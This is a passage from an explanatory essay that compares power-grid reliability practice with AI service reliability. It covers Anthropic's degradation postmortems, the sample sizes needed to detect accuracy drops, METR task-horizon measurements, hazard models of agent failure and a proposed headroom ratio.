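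*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that majority voting can fail too. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. When models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong answer could easily win the vote.

Voting is more likely to help when the models are about equally good. Among such models, Chen found that a group with less correlated errors did better than one with highly correlated errors. Keeping a different model as a spare makes the most sense for tasks where a computer can check the answer. If the first model writes a program that fails its tests, the system can switch to the second model. Many wrong answers produce no such signal, so even a very different spare would go unused.

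### Data centers that left the grid together

Power grids can also have copied faults. Their equipment mostly wears out one piece at a time, but many devices can have the same settings, as the relays on the five lines at Niagara did in 1965.

NERC's *Incident Review* reports that on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Short circuits are often brief, so automatic equipment disconnects a faulty line and then tries to re-energize it. This fault was permanent, and each attempt caused another short circuit. The line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's protection cleared every short circuit properly.

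During each fault, the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. Data centers have batteries for such dips, and many return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. But some also count the dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, they switch to backup power and stay there until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at that point. In total, about 1,500 MW disconnected, all of it from data centers, and most of it did not return for hours.

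PJM, the regional grid operator, places the event in the area in and around Virginia that the utility Dominion serves, which has a very large concentration of data centers. The loss of one line is a credible contingency, and the remaining lines handled it. But planners had not expected so many customers to react to it in the same way. They had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of a large generator, which lowers the grid's frequency, but not for a loss of demand on this scale, which raises both frequency and voltage. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60, and voltage at 7% above its nominal level. NERC judged that neither was dangerous this time, though operators had to disconnect equipment to bring the voltage down.

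A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, after a conductor came loose on another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. By preliminary figures, data centers first disconnected 2,970 MW. The drop in load raised the voltage, which prompted others to disconnect another 1,099 MW about a minute later. PJM put the total at about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of its demand and the most it had ever lost in this way. Wharton reported in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026) that frequency reached 60.092 hertz and that no relay had malfunctioned. The grid was flexible enough to rebalance within nine minutes.

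Each data center's protection worked as intended, since the computers kept running. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, an AWS engineer who designs data center power systems, blames the tripping on the industry's habit of copying reference designs from one campus to the next. Savalia writes that "correlated design produced correlated tripping," and recommends abandoning the counting schemes and coordinating the settings with how utilities re-energize their lines.

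NERC recommended that grid operators require models of how large customers respond to disturbances and study how much demand a fault could remove. Without these models, engineers running a contingency analysis could remove the line, find every remaining line within its rating, and miss the 1,500 MW drop in demand. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to file its first mandatory standards for data centers and similar loads by December 31, 2026. Those standards will not yet set minimum requirements for the voltage dips that data centers must tolerate without disconnecting. PJM expects those requirements in 2027.

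## Wrong answers without an outage

During the July 2024 disturbance in Virginia, the grid's relays could act so fast because a short circuit is easy to recognize, since current jumps and voltage drops. Nobody has to judge whether a line is faulty before the grid uses the headroom elsewhere.

Failed requests to an AI model are nearly as easy to spot. At 17:23 UTC on June 16, 2026, requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models began to fail, and the failure rate reached about 10%. The company posted a public notice six minutes after the failures began and ended them in just under two hours, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026).

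But a server can also keep answering on time while its answers get worse, which is called silent degradation. A load balancer usually checks only that a replica responds, so it keeps sending requests to the faulty one while spare capacity on healthy replicas stays idle. If the balancer favors replicas with few requests in progress, a fault that makes answers shorter will even increase the faulty replica's traffic.

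### Three bugs in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that run its Claude models:

| Bug | Dates | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 4 | Sonnet 4 |
| Stray characters and broken code appeared in answers | August 25 to September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | August 26 to September 12 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 |

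The routing bug at first sent about 0.8% of shorter requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing so that Sonnet 4 could read up to a million tokens at once. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more there. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

Routing was also "sticky," so a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some people therefore had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Sonnet 4 in this period had at least one message misrouted.

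The stray characters came from misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers sometimes gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so a Thai greeting might appear in an English answer. According to Anthropic's first notice, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the trouble with Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours. Willison thought the case notable because complaints that models have got worse often turn out to be unfounded.

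The bug that dropped words goes back to December 2024, when engineers found that the TPU servers occasionally lost the most likely next token. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks among the likely ones. Two steps of this calculation used different numerical precision, 16 bits and 32 bits, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it.

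It had also hidden a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), the shortcut returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation and began investigating only late in the month. Its engineers already ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to a small canary group first. The evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with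 that day's load-balancing change.

The routing bug ran for 30 days before the first fix. Engineers finished installing that fix on the last platform, Amazon's, on September 18. They also reversed the two TPU changes, added a test for unexpected characters, and replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation that is slightly less efficient. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the live service. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes one reader, Mike Hearn, who complained that the published test for the compiler fault behind the shortcut only printed its results, whereas a proper unit test would have run automatically and reported a failure.

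Healthy servers were available throughout. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and the two TPU bugs did not reach customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google. Varied hardware gives some protection against shared bugs, but each kind of chip needs its own optimizations, which create more places where a silent fault can start.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later Anthropic had another silent decline in quality, this time while the model servers were working properly. The problem was in the software that selects what Claude Code and two related products send to the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traces the decline to three changes.

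On March 4, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium, because some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and a message in the product explained the decision. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7. Better monitoring would not have helped much, because the company had already measured the decline but misjudged how much users would mind it.

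On March 26 Anthropic introduced a bug in Claude Code, which normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made an edit. After a long pause, the provider's cache no longer holds the conversation, so the model has to process it again. The new code was meant to reduce this processing by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also kept the cache from working properly, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits early.

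This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and they fixed the bug on April 10, after 15 days. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

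The last change came on April 16 with the release of Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. With enough evaluations, one will show a drop by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when both models show it. Anthropic withdrew the limits on April 20.

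The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude had shifted from studying code first to editing it first. The article adds that Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims. It also quotes a Reddit user who observed that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the tool directly, but that in an automated pipeline the damage may surface only several tasks later.

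Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code and to test every change to its standing instructions on each model. Changes that could lower quality will also reach users gradually, with "soak periods" in which engineers wait and watch before expanding the release.

### The alarm that stopped in 2003

Power grids can also fail silently, though usually in the systems that monitor the lines. At about 2:14 p.m. on August 14, 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working. The utility's operators received no new alarms and took this to mean the grid was fine. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), they did not suspect the software for about an hour and a half.

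At first this did no harm. BTW Media points out that the grid was still within its operating limits just before 3:05 p.m., when a major line near Cleveland touched a tree. The grid's protection worked at that level, as relays disconnected the line and its load moved to others. But the operators who should then have prepared the remaining lines for another failure did not know that anything had changed.

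The rules of the time required operators, "upon finding" that their grid was no longer in a reliable state, to restore it as soon as possible and within 30 minutes at most. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that FirstEnergy had failed to do this after the loss of the line. Other utilities and one of the company's own power stations had telephoned with signs of trouble, much as users warned Anthropic, but the operators could not match the calls with anything on their screens. More lines failed over the next hour, and then the cascade began. It cut off power to 50 million people (Shepard, 2003, *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*).

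Voltage was another available but misleading warning sign. At one substation near Cleveland, it was just below 96% of normal before the first line failed and about 93% an hour later. FirstEnergy accepted anything down to 90%, while two of its neighbors set their normal minimum at 95%. Meanwhile, generators in the Cleveland-Akron area used up their reserves of reactive power. The Task Force warns that voltage alone is "a poor indicator of voltage stability," since a grid can be close to collapse at a voltage that operators consider normal. An AI server's response time can similarly look fine while the answers are bad.

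A working alarm might not have been enough to prevent the blackout. FirstEnergy's study for that summer mainly covered single failures, assumed that every transmission line and transformer would be in service, and did not calculate how much power the Cleveland area could import before its voltage collapsed. Even so, the investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by cutting off power to part of the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*.

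The alarm failure gives AI providers a reason to test the monitor as well as the model. Engineers can periodically insert known bad answers into the monitored stream and check that an alert follows. If it doesn't, a lack of alerts is not evidence that the model's answers are correct.

### How many answers it takes to notice a decline

Suppose a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly and a fault lowers this to 87%. A provider can watch for such a fall by regularly putting test questions to the live service and grading the answers. The number it needs is roughly

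n = [ (z₁ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

where p₀ is the normal accuracy, p₁ is the reduced accuracy, z₁ depends on how many false alarms the provider will tolerate, and z₂ on how sure it wants to be of catching a real fall. If a healthy service may set off the alarm in 5% of tests, z₁ is 1.645. For an 80% chance of catching the fall, z₂ is 0.842. Then

n = [ (1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.336) / 0.03 ]² ≈ 670

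The alarm would go off if fewer than about 590 of the 670 answers were correct.

This assumes that the normal accuracy is known exactly, that the graders make no mistakes, that the questions are as hard as before, and that errors in different answers are independent. If the provider doesn't know the normal accuracy and has to measure the old and new versions side by side, each on its own random set of questions, it needs about 1,400 graded answers from each. A grader that mislabels 10% of both good and bad answers shrinks the visible fall from 3 points to 2.4, which raises the number of graded answers needed from 670 to about 1,640.

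A 5% false-alarm rate is also too high for frequent tests. A provider that tested every hour would have more than one false alarm a day. Cutting the rate to 0.1%, or about one false alarm every six weeks, takes roughly 1,630 answers per test. These numbers are manageable for a large company if a computer can grade the answers, but much harder to reach if a person has to grade them.

Detection gets much harder when a fault affects only some requests. Anthropic did not publish how far accuracy fell on the misrouted requests. If it fell by 3 points, then with 0.8% of requests misrouted, average accuracy across all Sonnet 4 requests fell by 0.024 points, and detecting that drop would take nearly 10 million graded answers. Even in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, it would have taken about 24,500, so an evaluation of a few hundred questions had almost no chance of detecting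 the drop.

### Comparing servers with one another

Keeping the results for each group of servers separate makes a partial fault much easier to find. Suppose one of ten equal groups has lost 3 percentage points of accuracy. The average for the whole service falls by 0.3 points, which takes about 62,000 graded answers to detect. Testing each group separately takes 670 answers per group, or 6,700 in all. Ten tests produce more false alarms than one, but a stricter threshold that holds the overall false-alarm rate near 5% still needs only about 12,400 answers in all.

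Asking both versions the same questions further reduces the number needed. Suppose a faulty server gets 4% of the questions wrong that a healthy one gets right, and gets another 1% right that the healthy one gets wrong. About 340 questions would then be enough, compared with 1,400 per server if each were asked a separate set, because differences in question difficulty would no longer add noise to the comparison. Engineers could also compare the probabilities that two servers assign to the next token, without waiting for a wrong answer. This would reveal a server that had dropped the most likely token, though the test would have to allow for the small differences that are normal between chips.

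These comparisons have to imitate real use closely. Test questions sent straight to each of Anthropic's servers could have missed the routing bug, because the fault was in how requests were assigned to servers. The questions would need to enter the service as users' requests do, with a record of which server answered. The bug in the token shortcut depended on batch size, so a test on a lightly loaded server might have passed. The Claude Code bug appeared only after an hour's pause, so no number of single questions would have revealed it, though a long session with a break that long might have.

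Comparing servers also fails if they all have the same fault. The provider then needs an older version to compare with, which a gradual release supplies until it finishes. At 100 graded answers an hour from each version, collecting 1,400 from each takes 14 hours. If a release moved to its next stage after 20 minutes, engineers could stop a version that crashes but would learn very little about a 3-point loss of accuracy. The evaluations behind Anthropic's canary groups in 2025 limited them in the same way.

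### Headroom after the fault is found

When a test identifies a group of bad servers, engineers can take them out of service, and the fault becomes an ordinary contingency. In the worst hour of August 2025, 84% of Sonnet 4 requests were still going to the right servers. Moving the other 16% there would have raised their load by about 19%, which they could have handled if they were running at 84% of capacity or less. At the 90% limit for ten equal replicas, they would not have had enough room. Moving the original 0.8% would have taken almost no headroom, so early detection also reduces the reserve needed.

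Automatic removal can také healthy replicas out of service. Suppose a monitor tests ten healthy replicas every hour, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, and removes any that fail. In about 9% of hours it would remove two or more, which is more than an N-1 reserve covers. If the answer key contained a mistake, the monitor might remove all ten, much as the relays at Niagara disconnected healthy lines. A provider can guard against this by limiting how many replicas the monitor may remove before an engineer reviews the failures.

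Spare servers would not have helped with the Claude Code changes, because the same software would have sent each new server the same instructions. The useful reserve was the previous version. Returning to it can be quick when only the software around the model has changed. If the model itself is new, the provider must either keep enough servers loaded with the old weights or wait while the old weights are reloaded.

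Headroom also cannot undo wrong answers that users have already received. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests an hour, a tenth of them on servers that have lost 3 percentage points of accuracy. It would give 300 extra wrong answers an hour. If engineers found the fault after seven hours, there would be 2,100 extra wrong answers among 70,000 suspect ones, and spare capacity equal to a tenth of the normal load could redo all the suspect requests in another seven hours. If they found it after 30 days, there would be 216,000 among 7.2 million, and redoing those requests would take another 30 days. By then, many of the users would have relied on the original answers in later work.

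## Whether an AI's competence has a measurable limit

A company could avoid some wrong answers by giving its model only work well within its ability. That would be a safety margin rather than headroom, but it would still depend on the N-1 rule's fifth premise, that someone can measure the limit. A grid operator can hold line A at 700 MW with confidence because the line's owner knows it can carry 1,000 MW. The equivalent for a model would be a level of difficulty below which it reliably succeeds.

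### Parnas's argument about continuity

In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the U.S. government on software for a planned missile defense system. He gave his reasons in a series of short essays, one of which explained why software is less reliable than other engineering products. Most older devices are continuous, meaning that a small change in input causes only a small change in output. Software isn't continuous, because a program has an enormous number of separate states and changing a single bit can move it from a state that works to one that doesn't.

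Safety factors depend on continuity. If a steel beam holds 20 tonnes in a test, an engineer can be confident that it will hold 10. But a program that correctly handles 1,000 records may crash on 999, because it processes them in pairs and the programmer forgot about the one left over. Using fewer records is no safer in this case, and tests with 998 and 1,000 records would both pass without detecting the fault.

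Small changes in operating conditions can cause large errors in the software that runs language models. One of Anthropic's bugs in August 2025 produced completely wrong results, but only at certain batch sizes. The models' answers can also change abruptly, because a tiny difference in the probabilities of two tokens can change which one a model picks, and a different token early in an answer can change the rest of it.

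One reply to Parnas is that a company may not need to predict each answer. Suppose it sorts 1,000 tasks by difficulty. It may be unable to predict whether the model will pass a particular task, but the share passed could fall smoothly from 99% of the easiest hundred to 10% of the hardest hundred. Life insurers similarly can't tell when a customer will die, but they know the death rate at each age.

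The company can use this as a limit only if it can judge a task's difficulty before the model starts, and if the smooth relationship continues up to the success rates that serious work requires.

### Difficulty in human hours

Task horizons are the best-known test of this reply, and they measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people to complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates instead. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

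METR fits a curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and even shorter if β is smaller.

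In March 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only a little over an hour. These horizons measure task difficulty, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a wide 95% confidence interval for the 50% figure, from 5.3 to 66 hours. A transmission line with a rating this uncertain would be hard to use. METR's suite has only about 230 tasks, and few of them are long enough to challenge the best models. When METR left out the tasks it has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done so well on a handful of public research tasks.

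The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of attempts by its professionals fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. METR's trend is therefore much better established than any one model's limit, but a company deciding what work to give a model needs to know the limit.

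Newer models have made the limit harder to measure. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The following month, METR (2026) reported that 38 of its hardest software tasks could not establish an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's abilities. Mythos 5 still sometimes misread subtle instructions.

The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One of these tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

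### Two tasks of the same length

How long a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for a model. METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. A limit measured on programming could therefore badly mislead a company that wants an agent to fill in website forms.

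Programming tasks of similar length also differ a great deal in how reliably an AI completes them. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This supports both Parnas and the reply to him. The average success rate is close to 50%, as the smooth curve predicts, but GPT-5 either nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails at most individual tasks, and a company can't tell which from a task's length. A company that gives GPT-5 the same kind of two-hour task every week could find out by testing it a few times, but if every task is new, the company knows only the average.

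Shortening tasks may also improve reliability less than the curve suggests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold cut from 30 minutes to 3 would therefore improve reliability little, while a tenfold cut from five hours to 30 minutes would improve it much more.

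Ordinary office work may be even harder for a model than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark projections with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI did their employees' real work. Projected forward, METR's measurements gave the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculated that this was 133 times the figure from inside OpenAI and 177 times the one from inside Google, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The projection relies on a separate capability index, and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But even if these problems accounted for nine-tenths of the gap, a company that trusted the benchmark would overestimate the limit more than tenfold.

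### A constant chance of failure

METR reports horizons at 50% and 80% success, but many jobs need 99% or better. To estimate a 99% horizon from those figures, a company needs a theory of how success falls with task length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple theory in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far, the hazard.

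If S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, a constant hazard means that

S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b)

because an agent that has completed the first part faces the second exactly as if it were a new task. Only an exponential curve has this property, so S(t) = e^(−λt), where λ is the hazard. Setting S(h) to one half gives λ = ln 2 / h, and the success rate becomes

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Solving for t gives the longest task an agent can do at success rate p:

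t = h × log₂(1/p)

An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have these limits:

| Required success rate | Longest task | Safety factor relative to ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 1 |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 3 |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 7 |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 69 |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 693 |

Aircraft designers commonly use a safety factor of 1.5 for structures. To reach 99.9% reliability by giving this agent shorter tasks, a company would need a factor of nearly 700, which would leave most of the agent's ability unused.

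Dividing a long job into short tasks doesn't by itself make the job more likely to succeed. If the agent does a ten-hour job as 200 three-minute tasks, each has a 99.65% chance of success, but the chance that all 200 succeed is still 50%. That chance improves only if something catches mistakes between tasks. If a perfect checker found every failed task and the agent had one more independent try at each, the whole job would succeed about 99.8% of the time. GPT-5's results suggest that a second try would often fail in the same way, and a perfect checker may be harder to find than a better agent.

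Many long tasks don't divide this neatly. METR points out that 1,000 separate one-hour math problems are not a 1,000-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier work can understand.

### Does the risk really stay constant?

Ord tested a constant-hazard model on METR's first set of results, which covered 170 tasks. It fitted the data about as well as METR's curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It also implies that a 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as an 80% one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9, which Ord considered within the margin of error. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that METR reported in March 2026, about 55 and 20 minutes. Their ratio is 2.75, so one measurement is above the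 predicted ratio and the other is below it.

Other models fit less well. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about ten times shorter.

People depart from a constant hazard even more. In METR's data, they completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant hazard, they would have completed only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The group also included people of different ability, which would make its success rate fall more slowly with task length even if each person had a constant hazard.

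Ord later changed his mind about AI agents. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with Weibull curves, which let the hazard rise or fall as a task goes on:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

A κ of 1 means the hazard rate is constant, and a smaller κ means it falls over time. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. In 2026 Ord concluded that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the risk declines as they get further into a task.

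Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes this retraction and shows that the evidence can't support it. Ord had raised the difficulty himself in a footnote to the original paper. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, with a half-life of one hour for half the tasks and ten hours for the rest. The agent will succeed on 72% of one-hour tasks and 41% of four-hour tasks. If the average followed a constant hazard, the four-hour figure would be 26%. At longer lengths, nearly all the successes come from tasks with the longer half-life, so the hazard seems to fall even though each task's hazard is constant.

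Zhao proves that a curve like METR's could come from constant, falling or rising hazards if β is below 1, and from constant or rising hazards if β is exactly 1. METR's repeated attempts at each task help distinguish these cases. If tasks differ in difficulty but each has a constant hazard, the chance of completing a one-hour task in both of two attempts should equal the chance of completing a two-hour task once. A higher chance of two successes points to a rising hazard.

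Zhao applied this test to METR's older task suite and found results pointing to a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the newer suite, the results pointed the same way for three of the five models with suitable data. But a version of the test restricted to tasks that people had completed under timed conditions gave no clear result for any of the ten leading models in the newer suite.

The test also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao's experiments, described below, show that this can be false. Results also differ between models. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which early mistakes made later ones more likely, which would produce a rising hazard. But those models answered without first reasoning at length, and a model that did reason at length stayed fairly accurate even at its hundredth turn.

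### From 80% to 99.9%

The disagreement makes little difference at 50% success and a great deal at 99.9%. The table below gives the longest task for an agent with a ten-hour horizon under each of the curves:

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | METR's curve, β = 1 | Weibull curve, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
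| 99% | 9 minutes | 6 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 36 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

The 80% figures differ by a factor of about two, which is hard to distinguish from noise in data like METR's, but the 99.9% figures differ by a factor of nearly 80.

Perhaps none of these limits exists, because models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial. METR found that such failures distort its curve. When it counted every Opus 4.6 attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new results were strictly better. Removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve drop more steeply, which lowered the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon.

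METR also tried a curve with a ceiling, in which an AI model fails at least 0.5% of the time however short the task. It chose that number partly from research on people, who fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. With this ceiling, the constant-hazard model gives a 99% limit of about 4.4 minutes instead of 9, and no 99.9% limit. Making the task easier would never raise reliability to 99.9%, as Parnas's argument implies, because the remaining failures don't depend on difficulty.

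Testing could show whether an AI's competence has a measurable limit, but the number of tests needed grows quickly with the reliability required. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time, a company needs 299 independent attempts without a failure. For 99.9%, it needs 2,995. METR said in its original paper that it had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence. It adds that tasks for a 99% horizon would have to be very short, which makes them difficult to design and to time on people. Broken tasks would also matter more, because one grading error in every 1,000 attempts would account for all the failures a 99.9% standard allows.

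The tests are much easier to run for one narrow, repeated job that a computer can grade. A company extracting dates from a single type of invoice could run 3,000 old invoices through the model in an afternoon. The result would hold only for that type of invoice, and only until the supplier changed its layout or the provider changed its model.

### The same steps in a longer task

The context length is the one limit that a model's provider states exactly. It is the most text the model can take in at once, counted in tokens. Accuracy can fall long before the input reaches this limit, so staying well below it may not provide a safety margin the way staying well below a power line's rating does.

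Zhao's experiments show how little extra input can worsen a model's performance. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and chains of simple arithmetic. The model received a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step, it had to multiply the current value by the next number in one list and add the next number from the other. A 48-step chain began with the same 24 steps as a shorter one, so the experiments could test whether the model did those steps equally well in both.

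The model made more errors on the same early steps when the chain was longer. In the first experiment, 697 of 800 attempts got the first 24 steps right when the chain ended there, compared with 573 when it continued to step 48. Most of the additional errors came near the halfway point of the longer chain. In a repeat with the model's recommended settings, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when they were the last steps and 13.4% when the chain continued.

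In another experiment that separated the causes, the longer lists accounted for a loss of 11.5 percentage points, while asking for more answers made little clear difference. The longer lists added 144 tokens to the input, and the model was allowed 32,000 tokens per attempt. The model also wrote more reasoning when the lists were longer, which may have caused the loss instead of the search through a longer list. Even then, a typical attempt at the full 48 steps produced only about 9,400 tokens of output, less than a third of the limit.

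A second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, did better at first but showed the same pattern on longer chains. It got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the chain had 96 steps. Longer lists caused about half of that loss.

The experiments tested two small models on one artificial puzzle, and the size of the effect may be quite different for a leading model working on a real project. But they show that a model is not necessarily safe just because its input takes up only a small part of the context length. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and presented the second half as a new task, its failure rate returned to about the level of a short chain. To use this remedy in practice, someone would have to verify that value first.

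### A proposed gauge of headroom for AI

If neither task length nor context length gives a dependable limit, a company might prefer a gauge that tracks how close a model is to failing. Reinertsen (2026), in *Inference Headroom Ratio*, proposes one:

IHR = C / (U + K)

C is the system's capacity to reach stable conclusions, U is the uncertainty in its environment, and K is the burden of constraints such as infrequent retraining. A ratio well above 1 means the system has capacity to spare. Reinertsen argues that the ratio could show that a system is close to failure while its accuracy still looks normal.

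The formula resembles a line's rating divided by its load, but an engineer can measure both of those in megawatts. Reinertsen acknowledges that nobody can, in general, observe C, U and K directly. The paper therefore tests the ratio in a simulation. It fixes C at 1, chooses U and K at random in each of 400 trials, and calculates accuracy as

accuracy = 0.96 − 0.22U − 0.18K − 0.28UK + a small random error

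A trial counts as a collapse if accuracy falls below 74%. Reinertsen fitted a curve to the results and found that the chance of collapse reached 50% at a ratio of 1.19 and changed sharply on either side.

U and K determine both the ratio and the accuracy, so the two were bound to move together. A few values, with the random error left out, show how:

| U | K | Ratio | Accuracy | Collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
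| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.67 | 81% | No |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 76% | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 69% | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 62% | Yes |

Accuracy falls steadily, by six or seven points from each row to the next. The sharp change comes from counting any accuracy below 74% as a collapse. When U and K are equal, that cutoff puts the boundary at a ratio of about 1.18. A cutoff of 80% would move it to 1.54, and one of 60% to 0.80.

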